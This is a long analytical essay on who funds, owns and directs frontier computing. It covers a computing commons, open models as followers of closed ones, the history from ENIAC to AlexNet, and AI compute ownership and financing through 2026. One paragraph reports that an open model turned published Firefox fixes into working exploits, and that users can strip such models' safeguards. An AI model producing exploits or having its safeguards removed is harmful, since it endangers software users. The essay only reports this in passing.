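Garrido-Merchán proposes governing AI in a similar way, and cites the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC, which give researchers access to public computers, as early steps. By Ostrom's standards, these are only partly commons. Garrido-Merchán writes that the members' right to change the rules most sharply separates a commons from a company or a regulator. If officials decide who gets time on a public computer, the arrangement is a form of state leadership.

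A true computing commons on the scale of the frontier would need a great deal of money, though perhaps less per person than one would expect. At nearly $40 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre, the cost divided among the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week would be:

$40 billion ÷ 1.2 billion ≈ $33 each

The harder problem is getting people to pay. If the commons published its models, people who paid nothing could use them too, so each person would be tempted to let others pay. If it kept the models for members, it would solve that problem but become a cooperative selling a closed product. That could still be worth having, since members would control a frontier lab, but it would give up the free copying that made Linux successful.

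### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is probably the best recent example of a community getting ahead of the companies. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the free AI agent in late 2025. People ran it on their own computers, gave it access to their email and calendars, and sent it instructions through ordinary messaging apps. Volunteers added new skills. It spread widely months before Meta launched Muse or OpenAI launched Dots. This fits the pattern von Hippel described, in which users build what they want before manufacturers know there is a market.

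In February 2026 Steinberger joined OpenAI to work on personal agents, and OpenClaw moved to a foundation that OpenAI supports. The code stayed open, so users kept what they had, but OpenAI gained the person who knew most about the project. OpenClaw had also always needed a language model, usually one that a company had trained. Companies had the money and compute to offer millions of people the kind of agent that the community had shown people wanted.

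### What a close follower can prevent

Supporters of open models can concede that companies train them and that they trail the frontier. A follower only a few months behind still limits what the leader can charge:

leader's highest price = follower's price + value of the leader's extra quality

If an open model can draft a contract for $1, and a leading company's better draft is worth $2 more to the customer, that company can charge at most $3. Anyone with suitable machines can run an open model, so its maker can't raise the price much either. Mozilla found that one open model scored two points below Fable 5 on a leading index and cost 30% as much. It also reports that the lowest price for a model of GPT-4's standard fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months.

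Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that this pressure has become more serious. In their view, nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, despite the excitement about it in 2025, but GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. Yet they put that revenue at more than $65 billion a year, so many customers will evidently pay a lot for models that are a few months ahead.

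Open models that trail closed ones also limit how long a company or government can withhold an ability. If open models are four to seven months behind at hacking, keeping a closed model from the public gives defenders roughly that long to prepare. This limit is good for people who fear a monopoly but bad for those with software to protect. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Nobody can withdraw the model, and its users can remove whatever safeguards it has.

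This check on the leaders lasts only as long as some company keeps paying for new open models. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight labs to run into funding trouble before their closed rivals do, and American chip rules are already slowing them. DeepSeek raised some prices to between two and five times their earlier level in August but was cutting prices again by October, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. If the releases stopped, people could keep using the open models they had, but those would fall further behind with every new closed model.

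Competition from followers also affects only what a leader sells. A lab that kept its best system private and used it for research would lose no customers to an open model. If the system made research ten times faster, a follower four months behind would lack more than three years of progress at the ordinary pace.

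## Who paid for earlier advances in computing

The argument that superintelligence would answer to users starts from the premise that mass demand pays for each generation of machines. The historical record supports this only from about 1980. Before then, the main customers were the US armed forces, other government agencies and large businesses. Often one group paid for an advance, another used it first, and a third benefited most later, so the record is also evidence on whether those who pay for a technology get to direct it.

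### Computers for the Cold War

The US Army paid for ENIAC, the first American electronic digital computer, which began operating at the University of Pennsylvania in late 1945. The Army wanted it to calculate artillery tables, but its first job was an early calculation for the hydrogen bomb, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing. In the years up to 1960, the government provided roughly three-quarters of the field's funding. During the 1950s, federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development. IBM built its 701 computer partly because it had assurances that the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore would each buy at least one.

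The most expensive project was SAGE, an air-defence system for tracking Soviet bombers. It grew out of Whirlwind, a computer that engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had begun for a Navy flight simulator. Whirlwind's expected total cost rose from $875,000 to almost $3 million by 1947, and the Navy planned to cut the project's annual budget from $1.15 million to $250,000. George Valley, a physicist studying air defence, rescued the project by persuading the Air Force that Whirlwind could help track bombers. Whirlwind's engineers developed magnetic-core memory, which replaced every other kind of computer memory within five years and remained dominant until 1973.

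SAGE cost an estimated $8 billion to $12 billion. IBM built 56 computers for it and earned more than $500 million. At the peak, 7,000 to 8,000 IBM employees worked on the project. IBM then used much of the technology in SABRE, the airline reservation system it marketed in 1964. By 1963, the company that wrote SAGE's software had trained more than 10,000 people, 6,000 of whom had left for other businesses.

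The Air Force, which paid for SAGE, arguably got less lasting value from it than IBM, the airlines and their passengers did. SAGE was designed to stop bombers, but by the time its last centre opened in 1963, the main threat to the United States was missiles.

### Who bought the first chips

An integrated circuit, or chip, puts a whole electronic circuit on one piece of material. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild soon worked out how to manufacture them. Private customers were sceptical. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided against using integrated circuits in its new System/360 computers. In 1962 the space agency NASA chose them for the computer that would guide Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II nuclear missile. Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, a study of the government's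 role in the industry, gives figures for the yearly sales of American manufacturers (the split between buyers is an estimate up to 1964):

| Year | Sales to the US government ($ million) | Sales to other customers ($ million) | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
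| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The government bought more chips every year, but its share of purchases fell by almost two-thirds because private customers increased their purchases from about $6 million in 1964 to $197 million in 1968.

In the middle and late 1950s, military buyers paid roughly twice as much as private customers for each semiconductor device, and they also influenced the technology. They wanted parts that were light, reliable and able to work in extreme heat, and their demand helped silicon replace germanium as the industry's main material. They often required that a second company be able to make each product, which spread technical knowledge among competitors.

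The armed forces were much better at buying chips than at inventing them. Between 1957 and 1963 the Army spent $26 million on a rival way of shrinking circuits, and the Navy and Air Force pursued others. Kilby's integrated circuit didn't fit any of these programmes, and he developed it at Texas Instruments without government money, although the company apparently had military customers in mind. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, Noyce estimated that an initial $2 million of government spending had led to about $100 million of research and development, much of which companies paid for.

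The transistor, on which all these circuits depend, was invented privately in 1947 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, which wanted better switches for its exchanges. Bell Labs feared that the military would classify the device, so it gave officials only a week's notice before announcing it. But AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and the National Research Council notes that what amounted to a tax on its customers funded much of its research. Telephone users therefore helped pay for the transistor, though they could not choose the project or switch to another company.

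### Why volume makes chips cheaper

Large sales make chips cheaper in two ways. They spread the cost of design over more units, just as having many customers spreads the cost of training a model. They also give manufacturers experience, which lowers the cost of making each chip. Many chips on each wafer of silicon don't work, and engineers gradually learn to waste fewer. In typical figures from Slomovic, about 9% of a new product's chips survive every stage of manufacture and testing, compared with 26% of a mature product's. That improvement alone cuts the cost of each working chip by almost two-thirds. Manufacturers also learn to use larger wafers and to fit more circuits on each.

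Economists describe the result with a learning curve, in which the price falls by the same proportion each time total output to date doubles:

price = starting price × *r*ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of times output doubles, and *r* is the fraction of the price that remains after each doubling. For one type of memory chip in the 1970s, *r* was 0.68. If output grows a thousandfold, it doubles about ten times, and 0.68¹⁰ is about 0.02, so memory that cost $100 at first would cost about $2.

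This is why the first buyers matter so much. Suppose ordinary customers will pay only $20 for that memory. The price falls to $20 after total output has doubled a little more than four times, growing about 18-fold. Until then, somebody else has to buy the chips at prices most customers would refuse, as NASA and the Air Force did with integrated circuits.

The learning curve would apply equally well, though, if the first buyers were a rich company or a few keen consumers rather than a government, as long as they bought enough. The curve also somewhat overstates the effect of learning, because customers buy more when chips get cheaper for any reason, such as a better design.

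### What the Pentagon got from time-sharing

The Pentagon founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. ARPA had its greatest influence on how people use computers. In 1962 it put the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider in charge of a new computing office. Licklider wanted people to work with computers directly and use them to think and communicate. His office started Project MAC at MIT, which received $25 million between 1963 and 1970, mostly to develop time-sharing. A time-sharing computer switches between its users so quickly that each seems to have the whole machine.

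Sharing made economic sense because of a rule of thumb for the large computers of the day:

computing power = constant × cost²

If ten departments pooled their budgets, they could buy a computer 100 times as powerful as any one of them could afford alone. Each department would get ten times as much computing for the same money.

ARPA funded Project MAC, and MIT's researchers were the first to use its systems. By 1967, about 20 firms were selling time-sharing to businesses in a market worth $20 million. ARPA also funded the ARPANET, which linked four sites in 1970 and 23 a year later. Robert Kahn and Vinton Cerf, who worked on the ARPANET, then developed the protocols that computers on the internet still use.

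The Pentagon paid for this work, but researchers mostly decided what to do with the money. Licklider's office justified Project MAC to the military as a way to improve command and control, while he pursued a broader aim. Most of the officials who chose the projects were academics on two-year tours, and each needed approval from only two superiors.

That freedom lasted only as long as the funder allowed it. In 1969 Congress barred the military from funding research without a direct or apparent military purpose. The ban was brief, but it pushed ARPA towards projects with quicker results, and by 1975 the Pentagon's funding for mathematics and computer science was at its lowest in two decades.

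### Personal computers and the Pentagon's lost influence

Intel introduced the microprocessor, a computer's central processor on a single chip, in 1971. The first customer was a Japanese calculator maker. By the mid-1970s hobbyists were building small computers around microprocessors, often at home. They paid for these computers and were the first to use them, as in the communities that von Hippel described. Apple and the spreadsheet then helped turn the hobby into a business, and IBM entered the market in 1981. American sales of computers and related equipment rose from $10.5 billion in 1970 to $155 billion in 1990. Many of the customers were companies buying machines for their offices, so the "mass demand" of this period came from businesses as well as households.

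Public money had still paid for some of the ideas. ARPA and NASA funded Douglas Engelbart's research at the Stanford Research Institute, where he developed the mouse. He showed it in 1968, along with a screen divided into windows. Xerox built on his work in its Alto computer. Apple co-founder Steve Jobs saw the Alto in 1979 and used many of its features in the Lisa and then the Macintosh.

Meanwhile the military had become a minor customer. The share of American semiconductor sales going to the military and aerospace fell from half in 1960 to 10% in 1979, and chipmakers lost interest in the military's special requirements. In 1979 the Pentagon responded with a programme to develop very fast chips of its own. The programme met its first technical goals, but its cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion, and by 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving the new chips. Intel,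 which had refused to take part from the start, was by then about to release a commercial processor with more than a million transistors.

That failure is good evidence that a state can lead by buying only while chipmakers depend on it for sales. A chipmaker that ignored the government in 1963 would have had almost no customers, but by 1979 it could turn the government down and still sell to almost everyone else.

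### The killer micros

The Livermore weapons laboratory commissioned the first supercomputer in 1955. In 1989 Eugene Brooks, a researcher there, predicted in an online discussion that microprocessors would take over supercomputing too. *ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS* (McCalpin, 1989) was one of the first replies. Brooks argued that the best microprocessors already beat supercomputers at calculations that proceed one step at a time. Supercomputers were still faster at vector calculations, which apply the same operation to long lists of numbers, but he expected microprocessors to catch up within a few years. He predicted that future supercomputers would consist of hundreds or thousands of ordinary chips, and that their makers would design little besides the connections between them.

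Brooks explained the economics a month later. Stein (1989), in *Evans and Sutherland quits the superbusiness*, had passed on the news that a graphics company was giving up on supercomputers. Brooks replied that the company was one of many victims of the "killer micros". Developing the Cray-3 supercomputer had cost more than $100 million, and he thought the market might be only a few tens of machines. If Cray sold 30:

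$100 million ÷ 30 ≈ $3.3 million per machine

That is the cost of development alone. A microprocessor that cost the same to develop and sold a million copies would need to recover only $100 on each. Raymond, who later wrote *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, agreed with Brooks and summarized the principle as "speed goes where the volume market is".

McCalpin's main objection was that ordinary chips didn't have fast enough memory. A vector calculation needs a great deal of data in every clock cycle, and buyers of ordinary chips had no reason to pay for memory that could supply it. Some of McCalpin's own programs ran more than 100 times faster on a supercomputer than on a good workstation. McCalpin also doubted that programmers could soon make thousands of ordinary chips work well together.

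Brooks was right about the processors. In 1989 the computer designer Gordon Bell had predicted that linked microprocessors would reach a trillion operations a second by mid-1995, for $30 million. In *Observations on Supercomputing Alternatives*, Bell (1996) expected a machine based on personal computer technology to reach that speed in 1996. Intel's ASCI Red did so in December of that year with thousands of Pentium Pro chips, which businesses also bought for office computers. But the memory problem McCalpin had identified has lasted, and the AI chips in today's data centres need fast, expensive memory that few home computers have.

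The state remained at the frontier of computing even after the arrival of killer micros. The US Department of Energy, for example, bought ASCI Red to simulate nuclear weapons. Office customers had paid for most of the chip's development, so the government got a faster computer for its money.

### From video games to AlexNet

A video game must calculate the colour of every point on the screen many times a second. Most of these calculations don't depend on one another, so a graphics processing unit (GPU) does a huge number of them at once. As players kept paying for more realistic games, manufacturers kept making faster GPUs. In *Stream Programming Environments*, a set of slides from August 2004, Hanrahan noted that games and media drove the GPU market and that GPUs were pulling further ahead of ordinary processors.

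Many scientific programs also consist of independent calculations, but early GPUs could do little except draw pictures. Researchers who wanted to use them for other work had to express their calculations as graphics operations. In *Brook for GPUs*, Buck, Foley and colleagues (2004) introduced a language that removed most of this work. They tested it on five applications, including a standard signal-processing method and the division of images into parts. Their programs performed about as well as GPU code hand-written by experts, and ran up to seven times faster than versions for ordinary processors.

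Two government agencies, DARPA and the Department of Energy, sponsored Brook alongside IBM, Sony and the GPU makers ATI and Nvidia, according to the Stanford University Graphics Lab's *Sponsors*. Ian Buck, the lead researcher, also had an Nvidia fellowship. He later joined the company and worked on CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007 so that programmers could use its GPUs for general-purpose computing. Most people who bought GPUs for gaming had no use for CUDA, but their purchases helped pay for the chips it ran on.

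In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used CUDA to train AlexNet, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs, on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards, which had cost about $500 each at launch. Training took five to six days. AlexNet won the main image-recognition competition with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Its success persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks.

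AlexNet needed about 1.43 billion operations to process one image. Learning from the image roughly triples that, and AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times:

training compute ≈ 3 × 1.43 billion × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations

In 2012 a small academic group could reach the frontier of image recognition with hardware bought in a shop. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about a billion times as much computation.

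Graphics cards are the best historical case for consumers as drivers of computing, because video game players paid for most of the hardware's development. Without millions of players, $1,000 would have bought far less computing, and the Toronto group already had to limit the size of its neural network to what its cards could hold. Canadian public funds had also supported neural network research in Toronto for years when few others were interested.

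Gamers helped pay for the development of graphics chips because they wanted better games, but they did not direct that development towards AI. Nvidia and a few researchers saw that the chips could also be used for AI, and Nvidia and the AI labs later benefited most.

### A game console's chip in a weapons laboratory

Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, combined consumer spending with state spending even more directly. It had about 12,000 modified versions of the processor in Sony's PlayStation 3 and cost $121 million, according to Physics Today's *World's first petaflop-capable supercomputer is retired* (2013). In May 2008 it became the first computer to sustain a petaflop, or a million billion operations a second. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009* lists it as the world's most powerful supercomputer for a year.

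IBM had to change the processor because scientific work needs more precise arithmetic than games do, as eWeek's *IBM Aims for a Petaflop* (2008) explains. Starting from an existing design still saved a lot of money. If a new processor of this kind cost $400 million to design, Los Alamos would have had to pay more than three times the price of the whole machine for the design alone. Spread over the more than 80 million PlayStation 3 consoles Sony eventually sold, the same cost comes to less than $5 each.

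Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Roadrunner* dates the laboratory's collaboration with IBM on the chip to 2002, four years before Sony's console went on sale. The government also decided what the supercomputer would be used for, including classified weapons research, and the players who had helped pay for its processor had no say.

### Mazzucato and her critics

The economist Mariana Mazzucato made the best-known case for the state's role in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013). She argued that governments take risks that private investors avoid, and that public money funded the main technologies in the iPhone, including the internet, satellite navigation and the touchscreen. She thought the public should therefore get a larger share of the rewards. The Navy and Air Force, for example, spent about $17 million on Whirlwind, and MIT then collected $25 million in royalties on its memory from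 sales outside the government. Taxpayers did benefit indirectly, through cheaper computers and taxes on the companies that sold them.

In *Funding a Revolution*, the National Research Council argues that federal money paid for most early digital computers in the United States and continued to enable breakthroughs afterwards. But it credits the personal computer largely to industrial innovation, while noting that federal research "also played a role".

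In *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020), a reply to Mazzucato, Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi argued that funding an ingredient of a product is very different from creating it, and that officials rarely foresaw what businesses would make of public research. They are right about foresight, since the Air Force did not build SAGE with airline booking systems in mind. But the same objection applies to consumers, because people who bought graphics cards to play games did not foresee that such cards would be used to train AlexNet. States and consumers both drove much of modern computing if paying for an advance is enough, but neither did if driving it requires foresight.

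A better objection is that these advances might have happened without the government's money. Computer makers also needed smaller and more reliable circuits, so they would probably have bought integrated circuits eventually. But IBM left them out of the System/360, which suggests that this would have taken years longer. It is harder to think of a private customer who would have paid for SAGE, or for a network with no obvious commercial use in 1969.

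The National Research Council reviewed prominent programmes that had influenced the industry, which makes public spending look more productive than it was on average. Slomovic's account includes more of the failures and quotes a 1977 MIT study, which found that almost no major semiconductor innovation had come directly from a defence project. The state therefore has a much stronger record as an early buyer of chips and a funder of open-ended research into networks and interactive computing than as an inventor of electronic parts.

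### One driver or a sequence?

The cases differ in who paid and who benefited:

| Advance | Main payers | First users | Later beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | US Army | Weapons scientists | Computer makers |
| SAGE | US Air Force | Air-defence crews | IBM, airlines |
| Transistor | Telephone customers, through AT&T | Telephone and military engineers | The whole electronics industry |
| Integrated circuit | Chip companies for the invention, the US government for early production | NASA, US Air Force | Computer makers, then consumers |
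| Time-sharing, ARPANET | ARPA | University researchers | Businesses, then internet users |
| Personal computer | Hobbyists, businesses, households | Hobbyists | Apple, Microsoft, office workers |
| AlexNet's hardware | Game players | Game players, then researchers | Nvidia, AI labs |
| Roadrunner | US government, with help from console buyers | Weapons scientists | Other supercomputer users |

No single group drove all of these advances. The pattern of states buying first and mass markets then expanding production fits SAGE and integrated circuits well. It fits the microprocessor and the graphics chip less well, because commercial customers bought both in quantity without waiting for a state to buy first. The early buyers were all willing to pay a high price for performance. The Air Force did so because it feared nuclear war, and a keen game player did so on a smaller scale by spending $500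 on a graphics card.

In other cases the mass market came first, and governments used the chips it had made cheap to build the largest machines, such as ASCI Red and Roadrunner. The customers who had paid for the chips' development had no control over what the government computed.

Consumer spending could support frontier computing because the most powerful machines used much the same chips as ordinary products. AlexNet ran on graphics cards sold for gaming, and Roadrunner used a modified console processor. That connection has since weakened, and console sales now do little to fund new frontier models. Nvidia designs its leading AI chips for data centres, which bring in most of its revenue, and few households could use such a chip.

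## Who pays for frontier computing now, and who owns it

Ordinary customers now pay for frontier computing only indirectly, through companies that rent the chips or advertisers who want their attention, so it is hard to say who is really paying. The owners are easier to identify because researchers can count machines without tracing whose money bought them.

### How companies came to own most of the machines

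In 2019 governments and universities still ran many of the leading AI machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) tracks how this changed, using a dataset of about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 that Epoch AI now maintains. Each system is on a single campus, contains chips suited to AI training and, when it began running, had at least 1% of the performance of the best AI supercomputer at the time. The researchers found candidates through company announcements, the TOP500 list and Epoch AI's records of notable models, then looked up each system's chips, owner and location by hand.

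Companies' share of the total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. In early 2019 the leading system was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 Nvidia chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and hardware that cost about $7 billion.

Public computing power kept growing, but more slowly than private computing power. Epoch AI calculates that public systems grew 1.8-fold a year and private systems 2.7-fold. At those rates, public computing power would grow about 19-fold in five years and private computing power about 143-fold.

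The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. Some of the gaps probably make the private share look too small. Google, for example, publishes very little about where it installs its own chips. Any secret government machines would make the private share look too large. Pilz and colleagues still think the overall distribution is broadly representative.

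Another method starts from the number of chips sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides those sales among buyers, using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Both methods indicate that companies own most of the machines, and because the methods have different gaps, their agreement is fairly strong evidence.

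Ownership is loosely defined here, because Epoch AI credits a company with chips that outside investors may partly own or that lenders may hold as security. The location of the chips is clearer. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The American government so has legal authority over the places where most of the world's AI compute is located, although it owns little of that compute itself.

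### What the machines do

Frontier labs are the best-known users of this computing. The table gives Epoch AI's middle estimates for December 2025, with the main owners of the machines each lab used:

| Lab | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | Main owners |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
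| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | xAI |

The order is uncertain, since Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated in May that these five labs together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimates in the table add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, but some of those chips were still waiting for installation. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and if it takes six months, about 12 million:

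labs' share with a three-month delay = 6.1 ÷ 16 ≈ 38%

labs' share with a six-month delay = 6.1 ÷ 12 ≈ 51%

CoreWeave reported a delay of about three months in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year, which supports the lower share.

Nobody outside the companies has a full breakdown of the rest. Smaller developers train and run their own language models, and many firms run open-weight ones. Other systems generate video, control robots or help biologists. A large part goes to ranking posts and choosing advertisements. The programs that order an Instagram feed are now large transformers, like language models, and outsiders estimated in mid-2025 that about half of Meta's AI compute went to systems of this kind. Google uses about half of its AI compute for its cloud business, which serves outside customers, and divides the rest between DeepMind and products such as search.

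This supports the view that consumers drive computing, because billions of people use feeds and search every day, while relatively few use the best language models. But advertisers also use the same chips, and they want different things from them than consumers do.

Frontier labs' share was also rising. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled.

### Who the labs' customers are

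The prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, gives the most detailed view of a frontier lab's income. The company's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion. About $3.8 billion of that came from customers who pay by usage, and $789 million came from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Most of the money came from businesses, which use the models to write software and do office work.

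Revenue then grew to $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, Mint (2026) reports. The five customers who supplied about a quarter of it paid about $8.3 billion, or $1.7 billion each on average. That is about twice what all of Anthropic's subscribers together paid in 2025. The company doesn't depend entirely on a few very large customers, since more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express.

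Many of these customers don't pay Anthropic directly. In 2025 it made 47% of its sales through Amazon and Google, which let businesses add Anthropic's models to their existing cloud accounts. The two companies collected the money and kept about 16 cents of each dollar, by Reuters' calculation. They can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and they sell competing models to the same businesses.

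OpenAI began with a much larger consumer business, but its revenue has also been shifting toward business customers. In April 2026 its chief revenue officer, Dresser (2026), wrote in *The next phase of enterprise AI* that business customers supplied more than 40% of revenue and would match consumers by the end of the year. They overtook consumers by late August. The finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that the company had started the year at 60% consumer and 40% business, according to TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* (2026). Total revenue had reached an annual rate of $40 billion by late August, so consumers were still paying at a rate of just under $20 billion a year.

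OpenAI is the best current example of a frontier lab with a mass market. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, but OpenAI still earns more from businesses than from consumers. Advertising made up only about 2.5% of its revenue.

### What investors are paying for

Anthropic's customers now pay for the computing it uses. In the first half of 2025, its computing bill was 201% of its revenue, so investors had to cover much of it. A year later the bill had almost quadrupled to $8.95 billion but was only 55% of revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts computing costs for the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, against revenue of about $17 billion.

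Investors' money has mostly stayed in the bank. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. (Anthropic's reported loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year came mostly from an accounting rule. As the company became more valuable, so did its debts that lenders could exchange for shares.)

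The cash lets Anthropic make promises that its present customers could not support. By late 2026 it had agreed to purchases and leases worth about $895 billion, almost all for computing, Mint reports. More than $70 billion of that falls due within 12 months, and more than $450 billion by 2030, according to BusinessToday. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter gives an idea of the risk:

yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate = 4 × $17 billion = $68 billion

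If revenue stopped growing, payments for computing over the next year would use up all of it before Anthropic had paid a single employee.

Anthropic must make many of these payments whether or not it needs the machines. They include at least $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a company in this position could go bankrupt if its revenue grew fivefold in a year instead of the tenfold it had planned. Investors and executives have decided how many machines to order before knowing whether customers will spend enough to pay for them.

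OpenAI seems to depend more on investors for its current costs. Its annualized revenue reached $50 billion in October 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). That equals the amount it had committed to computing for 2026, but its revenue was running at a lower rate earlier in the year, and it also has to pay staff and other expenses.

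### Circular financing

Some of the labs' investors are also their suppliers. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and may add $15 billion, while Google has put in about $23 billion and may add $20 billion. Anthropic then pays both companies for computing. Critics call these deals circular because an investor gets its own money back as revenue. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says the cloud companies are financing their own customer.

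If suppliers supplied all the money, the demand for data centres would be an illusion. The figures for Amazon and Google put a limit on this:

invested or promised = 18 + 15 + 23 + 20 = $76 billion

Anthropic's minimum payments to the two = 110 + 114.5 = $224.5 billion

share the investments could cover = 76 ÷ 224.5 ≈ 34%

Even if Anthropic returned all of the investment as payments, it would still need to find two-thirds of the payments elsewhere. The circular deals are therefore too small to replace real customers, but large enough for construction to start before those customers arrive. They also concentrate the risk, because if demand is weaker than expected, Google could lose a major tenant just as its shares in that tenant fall in value.

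Chipmakers also help finance computing for AI companies. In a deal called Big Sky, a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. Broadcom, a chipmaker that would profit from the sale, guaranteed most of the debt and later announced a similar deal for $63 billion. According to Morningstar, Nvidia guarantees large debts for OpenAI's data centres, and OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips in return. *The State of the AI Market in Wartime* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares as part of an agreement on six gigawatts of chips.

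Suppliers and outside investors both took part in Anthropic's share sale in November 2026. Google, Microsoft, AMD and Nvidia joined a private sale of $26 billion in shares, of which Nvidia was to buy $10 billion. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that the public offering raised $81.3 billion and that investors had asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were available. Many investors who do not sell chips were therefore willing to put money into the company, although the founders' special share leaves them little say in running it.

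### The hyperscalers and Nvidia

Cloud companies justify their investment partly by the money that labs promise them. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Most of the money goes on chips and data centres. Together with Oracle, the four companies invested the equivalent of 2.3% of US national income in the first nine months of the year, though some of the money went abroad. Private companies are leading an investment boom that Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) describes as much bigger than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, both of which the American state led.

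Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for frontier computing out of their own profits. In the third quarter of 2025, Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left from their operations after capital expenditure. In the same quarter of 2026 they were $45.2 billion short, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's Russian-language report *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to raise $85 billion from investors, and Meta $95 billion with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

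Customers of the large technology companies still provide most of the money for data centres, but the companies now spend more than those customers bring in, and investors are making up the difference. This is a significant change from 2025, when a defender of the view that consumers pay could say that the money came from Amazon shoppers and from advertisers trying to reach people on Google and Instagram.

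Chipmakers receive much of this spending. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported on 17 November 2026, and data centres supplied about 93% of it, according to Xinhua. Four or five customers accounted for roughly half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, Epoch AI reports. Nvidia used to depend on millions of gamers who each bought one card, but it can now lose more by disappointing one hyperscaler than by disappointing all of them.

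### Outbidding consumers for memory

In 2026 AI companies and consumers also began competing for the same parts. DRAM is the working memory in computers and phones, and AI chips need a fast type of it called high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers make the fast type on the same silicon wafers as ordinary DRAM and sell it for about 30% more, so they have been moving production towards it. AI data centres will take about 70% of all DRAM in 2026, according to a projection in Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026). Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make about 90% of the world's DRAM.

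DRAM sales reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, but shipments had grown by only about 4%, according to research that TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports. Those two figures imply how much the average price rose:

new price ÷ old price = 4.69 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 4.5

Buyers were spending more than $150 billion extra in three months for almost the same quantity of memory.

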